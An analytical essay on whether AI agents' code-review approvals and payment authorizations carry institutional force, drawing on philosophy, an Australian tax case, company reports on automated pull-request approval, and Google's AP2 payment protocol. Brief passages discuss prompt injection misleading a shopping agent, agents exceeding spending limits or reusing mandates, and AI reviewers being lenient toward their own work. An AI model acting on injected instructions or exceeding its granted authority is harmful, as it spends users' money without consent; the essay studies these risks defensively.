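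Hohfeld's definition of a power suggests another way to classify an agent's favourable review. Hohfeld said that when a legal change depends on facts that people control by their will, the person whose will is decisive has the power. Other legal changes follow from facts that no one controls in this way, such as the passage of time. If a lease provides that the rent rises with inflation, the tenant owes more when the statistics office publishes a new figure, but the office has not exercised a power over the rent. An agent's favourable review could likewise be an event to which people have attached a consequence in advance. It could then satisfy a merge requirement without being anybody's act of approving.

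### Whose act it is

Philosophers have debated these possibilities mainly for chatbots, asking whether they can perform speech acts such as asserting, promising and ordering. On the most sceptical view, a language model is only an instrument. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that its outputs are literally meaningless and that people learn from them through a kind of make-believe. Mallory connects this to how people gain knowledge from scientific instruments.

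A Kantian argument reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of goals. Organisms maintain themselves and have goals of their own, while mechanisms have only the goals that others set for them. If speaking requires goals of one's own, a language model is not yet a speaker. Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues instead that language models cannot understand causes and so cannot understand other minds. The claim about causes is hard to maintain for agents that find a fault in a program by changing one part at a time and rerunning it.

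The sceptics' arguments are about whether a program approves anything in the sense that a colleague does. Even if the sceptics are right, a team could still require a certain output from a certain program before anyone may merge, just as a landlord and tenant can tie the rent to a number.

*AI assertion* (Butlin and Viebahn, 2025) sets two conditions for a system to make assertions. The system's outputs must have the function of describing things, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. Models that have only learned to predict text fail the first condition. Further training for correctness may enable a model to meet it, but people still cannot sanction such a model. Butlin and Viebahn explain that losing credibility is a sanction only if it is bad for the asserter, and nothing is good or bad for a system without interests.

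This argument is strong for assertion, where a speaker vouches for something and can lose credibility over it. It also applies well to promises, which likewise make the speaker answerable to somebody. It applies less well to approvals, because an approval changes a status, and a rule can tie that change to almost any recognizable event.

Butlin and Viebahn also note that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, in which the system produces the words but a person makes the assertion. Many philosophers extend this idea to other speech acts. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes Philip Nickel's 2013 view that holding a computer system accountable for a promise is "absurd", and that any ultimate responsibility lies with people or companies. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel wrote in 2022 that such systems speak on behalf of the engineers who designed them. That is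 a poor fit for a shop's AI agent, because a customer who accepts a refund offer from the shop's website is dealing with the shop and may never learn which company trained the model.

In 1913, the German philosopher Adolf Reinach gave an account of acting on another's behalf. A representative makes a promise in another person's name, and the obligation falls on that person if they gave the representative the power to make it. This fits a purchasing or support agent in many respects. But Reinach held that the representative performs a genuine act and that a genuine promise requires an intention, so software without intentions could not be a representative in his sense.

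A defender of the proxy view could compare the agent to a messenger, who needs no intention about the content of a message because someone else has already supplied that intention. The comparison works when a support agent repeats the shop's published returns policy, but it fails when the agent devises a special refund for one customer, because nobody at the shop had made that offer before the agent wrote it. The defender would have to say that the shop adopted such offers in advance by giving the agent the job. This is plausible, and it means the intention was formed when the shop decided to deploy the agent, well before the promise.

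In code review, the proxy view has a different problem because it is unclear on whose behalf Copilot approves. If it is the developer who requested the review, the developer has in effect approved their own change, which GitHub does not allow. If it is the administrator who turned approvals on, the approval comes from someone who may never have seen the change. GitHub supplies the reviewer but has no say over what a customer's team should merge. It seems better to treat Copilot's approval as an event that has a consequence under the team's rule. The proxy view suits payments and promises, where it is obvious who pays or owes.

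Löhr thinks the proxy view fails for advanced chatbots. The paper imagines a future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that learns from its user. If the user tells it to turn on the oven at six and dinner is cold, Löhr argues that complaining to Amazon makes no sense, because the device is not defective and is still learning. The user still has a complaint against someone, and only Alexa is left. Löhr concludes that we must either broaden our notion of responsibility to include such systems or accept that they don't really speak.

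The argument depends on the premise that a company can sell a device that makes promises and then disclaim those promises because the device is still learning. Many customers would dispute that. Löhr also concedes that when Alexa orders chocolate, the buyer owes Amazon money, Amazon owes the buyer chocolate, and Alexa owes nothing. This concession matters more for institutions, because buying, unlike turning on an oven, is an institutional act. So by Löhr's own account, the proxy view still holds in the sort of case where institutional force is at stake.

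Others give the system itself a larger role without claiming that it has a full human mind. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, take the middle position that chatbots make "proto-assertions". AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, argues that a chatbot is a social agent because it can hold a conversation, even if it has no beliefs or intentions about what it says. AbuMusab distinguishes this from moral agency, which involves responsibility for one's actions. Institutional power is separate from both. A visitor to an office may converse well and be responsible for their actions, yet have no power to approve anyone's expenses.

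*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) sets aside the question of what an AI system really is and treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers to solve practical problems. It proposes splitting up the bundle, so that an AI system could, for example, be a party to contracts without anybody having to decide whether it is conscious. Its main precedent is maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay for harm when the owner is out of reach. A court could likewise seize the operating funds of an AI system that is still running after its owner is gone.

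This proposal would supply something like the sanctions that Butlin and Viebahn find missing, at least from a creditor's point of view. But the ship example concerns liability for harm, and the fact that a ship can be arrested doesn't mean it can sign a contract. A legislature that wanted AI systems to make contracts in their own name would have to grant them that power as well. Leibo and colleagues are right that it could do so without settling what the systems are.

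### A letter that nobody had read

In *Pintarich*, an Australian tax case, the judges had to decide whether a computer-generated letter could count as the exercise of a legal power when no official had reached the conclusion in it. The software was a template system far less capable than a current AI agent, which makes the legal question easier to isolate.

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and about $335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the request went to Celantano. Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December. Pintarich remembered Celantano saying that if he paid by February, "it will all be over and done with". Celantano's note recorded that the tax should be paid in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich asked for the arrangement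 in writing to take to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the system produced and sent a letter he had not read. It read, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", and described this "payout figure" as including interest. The bank lent Pintarich money in reliance on the letter, and he paid on the agreed day. The office then told him that it was still considering the interest, and later that it had issued the letter in error. In May 2016 it waived only part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the power to waive had already been exercised through the letter, so the office could not decide the matter again.

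Pintarich lost at trial. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that the judge saw no evidence of the deliberation that a decision required. On appeal, all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia agreed that his reading of the letter was a natural one, but he lost again, two to one. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, held that a decision to waive interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay, but neither he nor anyone else had reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to waive it.

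In Austin's terms, the majority treated the missing conclusion as a misfire. Justice Kerr, who dissented, treated it as a fault in an act that had taken place. He compared the letter to one that an official dictates, a typist gets wrong, and the official signs without checking. His test was whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He still required the official to have the power to make the decision, so people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher. Celantano had the authority to waive the interest and was responsible for Pintarich's request, and nothing in the letter should have alerted Pintarich to a mistake.

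The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair and make official letters less dependable, but thought such cases would be rare. An agency would also usually need evidence that its letter did not reflect a real conclusion. Kerr doubted that such cases would be rare, given how many decisions already involved automated systems, and he is more persuasive on this point now that agents can write individual letters in great numbers. The evidence requirement offers less protection than it seems to, because the agency's own staff are the main witnesses to what they were thinking, and an official who has not read a letter can more easily disown it than one who has.

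The tax office had a stronger argument based on the statute. In a case like Pintarich's, the Commissioner may waive interest only if "satisfied" of certain things, for example that special circumstances make it fair. Being satisfied is a state of mind, so the power to waive interest arguably depends on a mental process. The majority mentioned this point but did not rely on it. Kerr answered that the statute also allows a waiver wherever it is "otherwise appropriate", so nobody reading the letter could have seen that anything was wrong. That answers the suggestion that Pintarich should have noticed a defect, but it doesn't show that anyone was satisfied as the statute requires.

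Kerr also described an outcome between a valid decision and no decision. Many flawed decisions have practical effect until a court sets them aside, and some are so flawed that the agency may treat them as void and decide again. The tax office chose not to argue that the letter was a flawed decision of this kind, and insisted that there had been no decision. This middle category suits errors by AI agents well because it lets people act on what they receive and lets an agency correct a serious mistake through a procedure that the recipient can contest.

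The appeal judges themselves asked whether Pintarich might rely on contract, or on a rule that stops a party going back on a representation others have relied on. They refused to let him raise these arguments so late, because the tax office might have called different evidence at trial. The court therefore left open whether the letter had legal consequences on other grounds. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court, Australia's highest, refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018. Its commentator found the debate over whether there had been a decision "intellectually engaging" but of no practical help in running a modern tax system.

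The majority and Kerr both treated the template software as an instrument, and neither claimed that it had made the decision. For the majority, it had produced words without a conclusion behind them. For Kerr, Celantano had used it to do his job, and its output stood as a decision in the Deputy Commissioner's name. They disagreed about whether the letter had force because they differed over what the law requires of a decision, and no theory of machine minds would have settled that question.

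If an AI agent granted waivers without an officer assigned to each case, its letters would not be decisions under the majority's approach unless an official had reached the same conclusions or a statute treated the computer's output as an official's decision, as a few do. Kerr's remarks about machines that decide without human thought suggest that he would be more willing to recognize such letters as decisions. But his reasons for finding a decision relied on an authorized officer who had handled the request and meant to send a letter.

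A company's policy can require a particular state of mind, much as the tax statute does. If the policy allows a change only once a developer "is satisfied that it is safe", Copilot's approval alone does not meet that requirement.

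## Approval: a verdict that removes a block

Approval gives a favourable verdict and removes a block. Several other acts are easy to confuse with it because they do only one of these.

The code-review product cubic, for instance, lets each team choose between assessments, which leave the block in place, and approvals. In "Shadow" mode, cubic comments on a change and shows what it would have approved. In "Live" mode, it submits a real approval on GitHub. A recommendation goes a little further than an assessment because it advises somebody what to do, but that person still decides.

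A test result can remove a block without being a verdict on the change as a whole. Many projects block merging until the automated tests pass. Passing removes the block, but it shows only that the program behaved as expected in the cases somebody thought to test, so the change may still be a bad idea.

Ratification comes after an action has been taken. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that clears some changes for merging immediately, on condition that a colleague reviews them later. By then the change is already in the main code, so a favourable review can't remove a block on merging. It determines only whether the change stays. If the change breaks something before the review, RADAR's clearance is what let it in.

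Meta also has programs that make the same mechanical edit in many places. It vets each program once, then accepts the program's changes without an AI review of each one. This is closer to an authorization than an approval, since nobody has given a verdict on any particular change.

An AI agent can withhold approval without rejecting the work. At the messaging company Customer.io, an AI system approves more than 60% of pull requests. When it does not approve a change, Bates explains in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, it has not necessarily found a problem. The change may exceed the system's limits on complexity, so a person has to look at it.

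### Approving without looking

Suppose a reviewer clicks "Approve" without opening the change. One view is that this approval is void, so the change never had permission to merge even though the software allowed it. Companies require approvals to get a second person's judgement, and this reviewer exercised none. The majority in *Pintarich* reasoned similarly about the tax office's unread letter.

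The opposing view is that an approval given without reading the change is valid but defective. It removes the block on merging, and the company can then withdraw it, order a new review or discipline the reviewer. Other people cannot see whether the reviewer read the change, and they build on the merged code in good faith. A reviewer might also skim everything, or read half the files closely and ignore the rest, so anyone who thinks uninspected approvals are void has to say how much reading would make them valid.

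SLSA's *Source*, part of a security framework for judging how far to trust a piece of software's origins, fits the second view better. It requires the platform to show reviewers clearly what a change would do, but it only recommends that their reviews cover security, so an approval given after a superficial review can still count. The standard is stricter about what an approval covers. If the author edits the change during the review, somebody has to review the edits too, because an approval doesn't extend to later edits.

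Approvals given without reading the change seem best treated as valid but defective by default, because other people need to be able to rely on the record. A company can still make inspection a condition of approval, in which case an unread change remains unapproved. An author who asked a friend to click without looking can't invoke that reliance to defend the approval.

If this is right, an approver expresses a verdict that need not reflect real thought, much as an insincere promise is still a promise. An agent's approval can be defective in the same way. Copilot skips certain types of file, so when it approves a pull request that contains such files, its approval may count for the whole change even though it inspected only part of it.

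### How LOW becomes an approval at Vercel

Vercel, a company that hosts websites, lets an AI system approve changes to its largest code repository, although the model inside the system never states that a change is approved. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) explain how the system works in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. The repository holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Until recently, a person had to approve every one.

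Now a Gemini model reads the title, description and changed lines of each pull request. It returns structured data containing quotations from the code, a rationale, a list of the changes and a risk level of LOW or HIGH. The risk level comes last so that the model has to quote evidence before it classifies the pull request. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure should be rated HIGH. Styling, tests, documentation, refactoring (reorganizing code without altering what it does) and features that are not yet switched on should be rated LOW.

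Other code then reads the risk level. If the level is LOW, the code submits an approval, which satisfies the merge requirement. If it is HIGH, the code posts a warning and a person still has to approve. Two fixed rules override the model. A change to 100 or more files is always HIGH, and files with designated owners always need a human review. The model has no tools, so it isn't an agent by itself, although Vercel calls the whole system one.

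Vercel introduced the system in three phases. In the first, the risk level appeared on the page only as information. In the second, the system posted the risk level as a comment with reasons, and engineers could report mistakes. A LOW rating led to an approval only in the third phase. The model answered the same question throughout, and its answer began to count as an approval because the code around it changed.

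A LOW verdict is an odd basis for an approval because it means only that the change is of a kind that seldom does much harm. Such a change can still be wrong, as when a documentation fix tells users to run the wrong command. The model also defaults to LOW when it finds no evidence of risk to quote from the code, and that can be enough for an approval. Phamous and colleagues tuned the classifier to prefer unnecessary warnings to missed risks, and it labels 92% of security changes HIGH. The remaining 8% would still merge without a person's approval unless one of the fixed rules applied.

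It is hard to say who judged such a change fit to merge, because the model put it in a category and the company had already decided that changes in that category could merge without review. Together these amount to a limited verdict, and "exemption" would describe it at least as well as "approval". Phamous and colleagues write that these changes "skipped review". GitHub still records an approval, so someone who reads the record a year later may assume that a reviewer checked whether the code worked. But each record now includes a written rationale, whereas 52% of Vercel's earlier approvals had no documentation.

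### What 671 unreviewed changes can show

Before the experiment, people approved over half of the pull requests in this repository without leaving a comment, and 18% within five minutes. These figures don't establish that mandatory review was "already theater", as Phamous and colleagues conclude, because a reviewer who reads a change carefully and finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment. Review can also improve code before a reviewer looks at it. Adams and colleagues point out that authors keep to higher standards when they know their peers will examine the work.

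Engineers later reverted (undid) none of the 671 low-risk changes that merged without review during the experiment, and 2 of the 513 (0.39%) that were reviewed. Phamous and colleagues say that skipping review made no measurable difference.

Zero reverts in 671 would be unlikely if the true rate were much above 0.6%. Even without a comparison, then, it is evident that engineers rarely have to undo these changes.

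The comparison between the two groups is much weaker because Vercel did not assign changes to them at random. Engineers could ask for a review of any change, and 43% of the low-risk changes got one. Engineers are probably more likely to ask when they are unsure of their work, so the reviewed changes may have been harder. Review may also have prevented further reverts among them.

The sample is also too small to reveal a modest effect. If the two reverts had fallen at random among all 1,184 changes, both would have landed in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. A randomized experiment would need nearly 6,000 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%. Even then, counting reverts would miss bugs that nobody noticed or that somebody fixed with another change.

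Vercel also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells AI tools to developers. To its credit, it decided before the test what rates of reverts and rollbacks would make it stop. A study like this can show that an arrangement worked in one repository without obvious damage, but not that reviewing low-risk changes is pointless.

Meta has far more data, from over 535,000 changes reviewed by RADAR. These changes were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR screens changes for low risk, so they would probably cause fewer problems whoever reviewed them. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not establish that RADAR caused the difference.

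In Vercel's experiment, the only rollback connected to an incident involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change HIGH, and a person then reviewed, approved and merged it. Phamous and colleagues write that the classifier caught the danger and "the human let it through", which is a fair warning against assuming that human approval is safe. But a HIGH label means only that a change is of a dangerous kind, and the classifier had not found the fault. The reviewer may have taken the warning seriously and still missed the problem. Either way, the person's approval was valid even though it was mistaken, and the label could only send the change to a person.

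### Which act is the approval at Ona

Ona, which sells AI agents for software work, keeps a person in the process at a different point. Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, describes an agent that sorts changes by risk, runs the code, compares each change with its ticket and comments on quality. The agent can approve a change with no other review if it has fewer than 1,000 lines and doesn't touch certain sensitive areas, such as database structure, infrastructure, login code and audit logs.

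A person must still press the merge button. Stark calls this merge the "traceable approval event for SOC 2". SOC 2 is an auditing standard that many software companies use to show customers that they have proper controls over their systems.

Under GitHub's rules, the agent's review is the approval. It gives a verdict and removes the block on merging, and the person who merges then uses the permission the review created. But a company can also require a person's decision before any code reaches customers. The person's merge satisfies that requirement, so it can be an approval under the company's rule even though it isn't one under GitHub's.

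For the merge to be an approval in the full sense, however, the person who merges must also present the change as fit. Stark's explanation of the time savings casts some doubt on this. When approval arrives within minutes, engineers still have the change in mind and "merge immediately". This suggests that the person who merges is often the author, whose opinion of the change was never in question. In those cases, no second person has approved the change, whether the approval is the agent's review or the author's own merge.

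Ona could find out how much the merge adds by counting how often people decline to merge a change the agent has approved. If they almost never decline, the merge is a record of who released the change, which is useful when something goes wrong, but not a second verdict.

Phamous and colleagues at Vercel argue instead that compliance frameworks require a consistent process in which changes are authorized, documented, tested and approved, and that manual review by a colleague is only one way to provide it. The customer-service software company Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding automated approvals, according to its *AI is approving our pull requests*. If Vercel is right, Ona does not need to call the author's merge an approval, but that merge would not satisfy an auditor who insists on an independent human verdict.

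In *Code review in the age of AI* (2025), GitHub promised that developers would always make the final decision to merge. It traced accountability in software to its own original design, which kept the merge button disabled until another developer had approved the change. At Ona, a human still presses the merge button, but low-risk changes no longer need another developer's approval.

### Independent evidence on AI reviewers

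Independent studies give a mixed picture of how reliable an AI reviewer's verdict is. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a benchmark in which twelve current models judged matched pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. This suggests that an AI's approval is fairly strong evidence that code is correct, though its refusal may be only weak evidence of a fault.

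Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found that AI reviewers performed much worse on less tidy material. The experiment used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all in Korean, each with five planted errors, some of them omissions such as a missing function. Even the best reviewing set-up found only about 40% of the errors in an average session. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the reviewers were models from early 2026 or before and an automatic matching program decided which errors they had found. Still, noticing what a change lacks is plausibly harder than testing whether a small module works, and reviewers of real pull requests have to do both.

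Developers also seem to find human reviewers more persuasive. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects, in which developers adopted people's suggestions more often than those of AI agents. *DeputyDev* (2025) reports a company's controlled experiment with over 200 engineers, in which an AI assistant significantly shortened reviews. None of these studies measures how often changes approved by an AI later do harm, compared with similar changes approved by a person. A company would most want that figure before letting an agent's verdict unblock a change.

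### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

AI agents increasingly write the changes as well. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories had no recorded review or only reviews by agents, though people may have checked some without recording it. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests with an AI review. In 208,145 of them, the same product wrote and reviewed the change. A product can run several models, so these figures don't show how often a model reviewed its own work.

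Many organizations have a rule called separation of duties, which bars anyone from completing a sensitive task alone. For example, the employee who enters a payment may not also release it. At its highest level, SLSA requires two "trusted persons" to agree to every change, and it defines a trusted person as a human. An organization may grant a "trusted robot" an explicit exception. By this standard, an AI reviewer never counts as the second person, whichever model it uses. Where a policy is less definite, whether an AI reviewer counts depends on the purpose of the second review.

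A model can be of some use in catching mistakes in its own work if it reviews that work in a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models rate code either in a new conversation or straight after writing it. The models were more lenient when the conversation implied that the code was their own. In one test, a model rated working code above failing code in 99% of comparisons in a new conversation, but in only 89% when it rated the code in the same response that produced it. Telling a model that it had written the code did not by itself cause the bias. A reviewer that shares the author's conversation is therefore a poor check, and hiding the author's name does little to help.

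A review by a different model may catch more errors than another review by the model that wrote the material. In Song's experiment, the original model and another company's model reviewed the material once each and together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But two reviews by the other model did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the advantage may come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining different ones. Song could not check the records of the original model's reviews against its raw output.

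Even different models are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) adds that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) finds correlated errors among 15 models that judged the same claims. If more accurate models share more of their errors, a second model could become a less independent check as models improve.

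Separation of duties also exists to stop one person from pushing through a change alone, so who controls the agents matters more here than which models they use. If a developer writes the instructions for both the agent that codes and the agent that reviews, that developer controls both, even if they run on rival companies' models. Two agents with the same model can be separate for this purpose if a security team configures the reviewer and the change's author cannot alter it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a related division of roles at OpenAI, where a separate agent takes the user's place in approving or denying a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted environment.

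SLSA similarly requires that nobody be able to influence a trusted robot's identity or code on their own. Copilot doesn't meet this requirement well, because the author of a change can rewrite the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it. GitHub already doesn't count a person's approval of a change they asked Copilot to write. By the same reasoning, a company should not count an agent's approval of a change if the change's author controls the agent's instructions.

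## Authorization: giving an agent authority over money and proving its limits

An approval concerns something that already exists, such as a finished code change. Someone who sends an agent shopping often has to give permission before anyone knows which shop it will choose or what it will pay. Permission given before the act is an authorization. Many people may soon be giving it to agents. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) relays Meta's figures for its Muse agent: 10 million people in the United States downloaded it in 40 days, shopping was its most common use, and purchases averaged over $200.

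### Grants, credentials and approvals

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) defines the main terms. Authority is the range of resources someone may use and effects they may produce. A permission is one specific operation a policy allows. In a grant, or authorization, the user passes some of their authority to the agent and sets conditions on its use. In an approval, the user or a chosen reviewer expressly confirms a sensitive operation or extends the grant.

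Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $120 on shoes, and it finds a good pair for $125. The $120 limit is part of the grant. If the agent asks to buy the $125 pair and the user says yes, that is an approval, and it covers only that pair.

A grant of authority is separate from an agent's identity and credentials, though either is easily mistaken for it. A bank may know for certain which agent sent a request but not know what the user allowed that agent to buy. A credential, such as a card number, lets the agent pay but doesn't determine what it may buy.

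Zhou and Zhang also point out that information can properly influence an agent without giving it more authority. If the agent reads on a shop's website that decent running shoes cost $140, it can tell the user, but the website cannot raise the user's spending limit. Circumstances can also change before the agent's authority expires. If the user buys shoes in person on Wednesday, an agent with authority until Friday may still buy a second pair.

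### Actual, implied and apparent authority

In agency law, an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. Actual authority is what the principal has given the agent, judged by what the agent reasonably understands from the principal's words and conduct. Implied authority is the unspoken part of actual authority and covers what the job ordinarily requires. An employee sent to buy a printer can presumably also pay for delivery.

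An agent has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a company makes someone its purchasing manager but privately forbids them to place orders above $5,000. A supplier who doesn't know about the limit can generally hold the company to an $8,000 order, even though the manager didn't have permission to place it.

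An agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority, because the outsider's belief that it does must rest on the principal's conduct. If a shopping agent tells a shop that its user allows it to spend $500, that claim alone does not establish apparent authority. But if the user links a card to the agent and sends it to the shop, the shop may be able to rely on those actions.

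These rules fit software imperfectly. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program cannot legally be an agent. A court that took this view could treat the purchase as the user's own, or ask what authority the user gave the company that runs the software.

### Open and closed mandates

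The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the user's grant of authority in a form that shops and payment companies can check. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate, which are digitally signed records of what the user allows. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the payment, including the amount and the card or account, and goes to the companies that handle it. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if somebody has altered the record.

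A closed mandate concerns one specific purchase. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase that the agent has yet to find. If the user is present at the checkout, only closed mandates are necessary, and AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the following steps:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a record of the checkout.
2. The agent drafts closed mandates for this cart and sends them to the "trusted surface", a screen that shows them to the user.
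3. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the merchant, which checks the mandate against the cart and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart. It then signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs a checkout receipt.

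The user's signature here is an approval, because the user has seen the one purchase it concerns.

If the user wants the agent to shop alone, the trusted surface shows and signs open mandates instead. These contain the user's limits and the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the cart against the user's limits on what to buy, and the credential provider checks the payment against the limits on spending. If either finds a limit its software doesn't recognize, it must treat the check as failed. It can also bring the user back to approve the purchase directly.

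| Record | Who signs if the user is present | Who signs if the user is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Merchant | Merchant |
| Open mandates | Not needed | Trusted surface, with the user's or agent provider's key |
| Closed mandates | Trusted surface, with the user's or agent provider's key | Agent, with its own key |
| Checkout receipt | Merchant | Merchant |
| Payment receipt | Payment processor | Payment processor |

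When the user is absent, the agent's signature can authorize a purchase only because a signed grant gives the agent that authority. In Searle's terms, the agent-signed mandate is the X that counts as an authorized purchase, the Y, and the user's limits are part of the context.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. The design therefore treats every language model in the process as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and ordinary code must perform every check. If a malicious website misleads the agent, the user's limits still cap the damage.

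The protection against buying twice is weaker. An agent could use an open mandate for one pair of shoes to buy a pair from each of two shops, and neither shop would see the other's order. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse the mandate unless a receipt shows that the first attempt failed, but compliance depends on the agent's own software. Payment companies may reject overlapping attempts, though AP2 doesn't require them to.

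### What a signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone with access to a particular key signed this exact record, but the key may not be the user's. In one of AP2's two models, the company that provides the agent shows the user the mandate, obtains consent, and signs with its own key. The signature is therefore the provider's assertion that the user agreed. The provider must ensure that the agent cannot use the key without the trusted surface, and merchants have to trust that it has done so.

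The phrase "non-repudiable proof of intent" in AP2's documentation is too strong a claim, even when the user signs with their own key. The agent drafts the mandate from its understanding of what the user wants, and AP2 does not specify how it should reach that understanding. If the agent misunderstands the request, the user may sign a mandate that doesn't match what they wanted. When the agent will buy in the user's absence, AP2 does require it to restate what it thinks it should buy and get the user's confirmation. That should catch many errors if the user reads the screen and the screen shows the details that matter.

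One of AP2's own samples shows how a user could miss a detail. The open mandate is for a pair of women's size 9 sneakers. The item's ID includes the size, but its title is only "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold". A user who saw only the title couldn't tell if the size was wrong.

Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, makes a more modest claim about Verifiable Intent, a related technology from Mastercard and Google, describing it as evidence of "what the user actually approved". AP2's dispute rules are similarly modest. Mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw, once somebody has checked that they match.

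This is still useful evidence. If the user's own key signed a $120 limit, the agent's provider can't later claim that the limit was $200, and the user can't easily deny having set one. The signature narrows the dispute to what the mandate meant and how the screen presented it. But the best evidence of a misunderstanding would often be the conversation where the user gave the instruction. AP2 is designed to keep such conversations private, so the record may stay with the agent's provider, the company the user is probably arguing with.

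### Running shoes for up to $120

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy running shoes for up to $120 by Friday. AP2 has no standard limit for "running shoes", so the agent lists the IDs of acceptable items. It sets a maximum payment of 12,000 cents, including any shipping charged in the same payment, and makes Friday the last date for payment. If the user meant that the shoes should arrive by Friday, the mandate omits that requirement, because AP2's date limit does not cover delivery.

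The table compares three purchases the agent might make before the deadline. The two US regulations define only unauthorized payments, so "authorized" in their columns means that a payment falls outside that definition.

| Purchase | AP2 mandate | Regulation E (bank account or debit card) | Regulation Z (credit card) | Visa's rule for agent providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pair, $118 | Authorized | Authorized | Authorized | Met, if the provider verified the instruction and kept records |
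| Wrong size, $118 | Authorized only if the item's ID was on the signed list | Very probably authorized | Probably authorized, but the user may be able to dispute the goods | Depends on whether the instruction included the size |
| A pair at $140 | Not authorized | Probably authorized | Probably authorized | Probably broken, because the provider did not enforce the limit |

Whether the mandate authorizes the purchase of a shoe in the wrong size depends on the item IDs in the signed list. If the list contained only the size 9 shoe, the merchant should reject an order for a size 10. But if the agent put the wrong size on the list, or the shop uses one ID for all sizes, the purchase passes every check and is authorized.

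The credential provider should refuse to issue a token for the $140 pair. The merchant might not notice the overspend, because the spending limit is in the Payment Mandate and the merchant normally receives only the Checkout Mandate. If the payment goes through anyway, a check may have failed, or the agent may have paid outside AP2 with a stored card. The agent may also have written a higher limit into the mandate, which the user signed without noticing. The mandate would then authorize the $140 purchase, even though the user had said $120.

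Regulation E is a US rule that covers electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the means of access, such as a card or code, until the consumer tells the bank that the person's transfers are no longer authorized. Under the bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the consumer is "fully liable" when a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority the consumer gave them.

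The $140 payment can therefore break the mandate without being unauthorized under Regulation E, because authorization under that rule depends largely on who gave the agent access to the account. The case for calling a payment unauthorized is even weaker when the agent buys shoes in the wrong size, because it had authority to spend the $118 and made a mistake only about what to buy.

An AI agent does not fit the definition neatly, because "person" there means a human being or an organization. The user bears the loss under either of two readings. If the agent is just the user's tool, the user initiated the payment, so it was not unauthorized. If the relevant person is the company that provides the agent, the exclusion applies because the user gave that company access.

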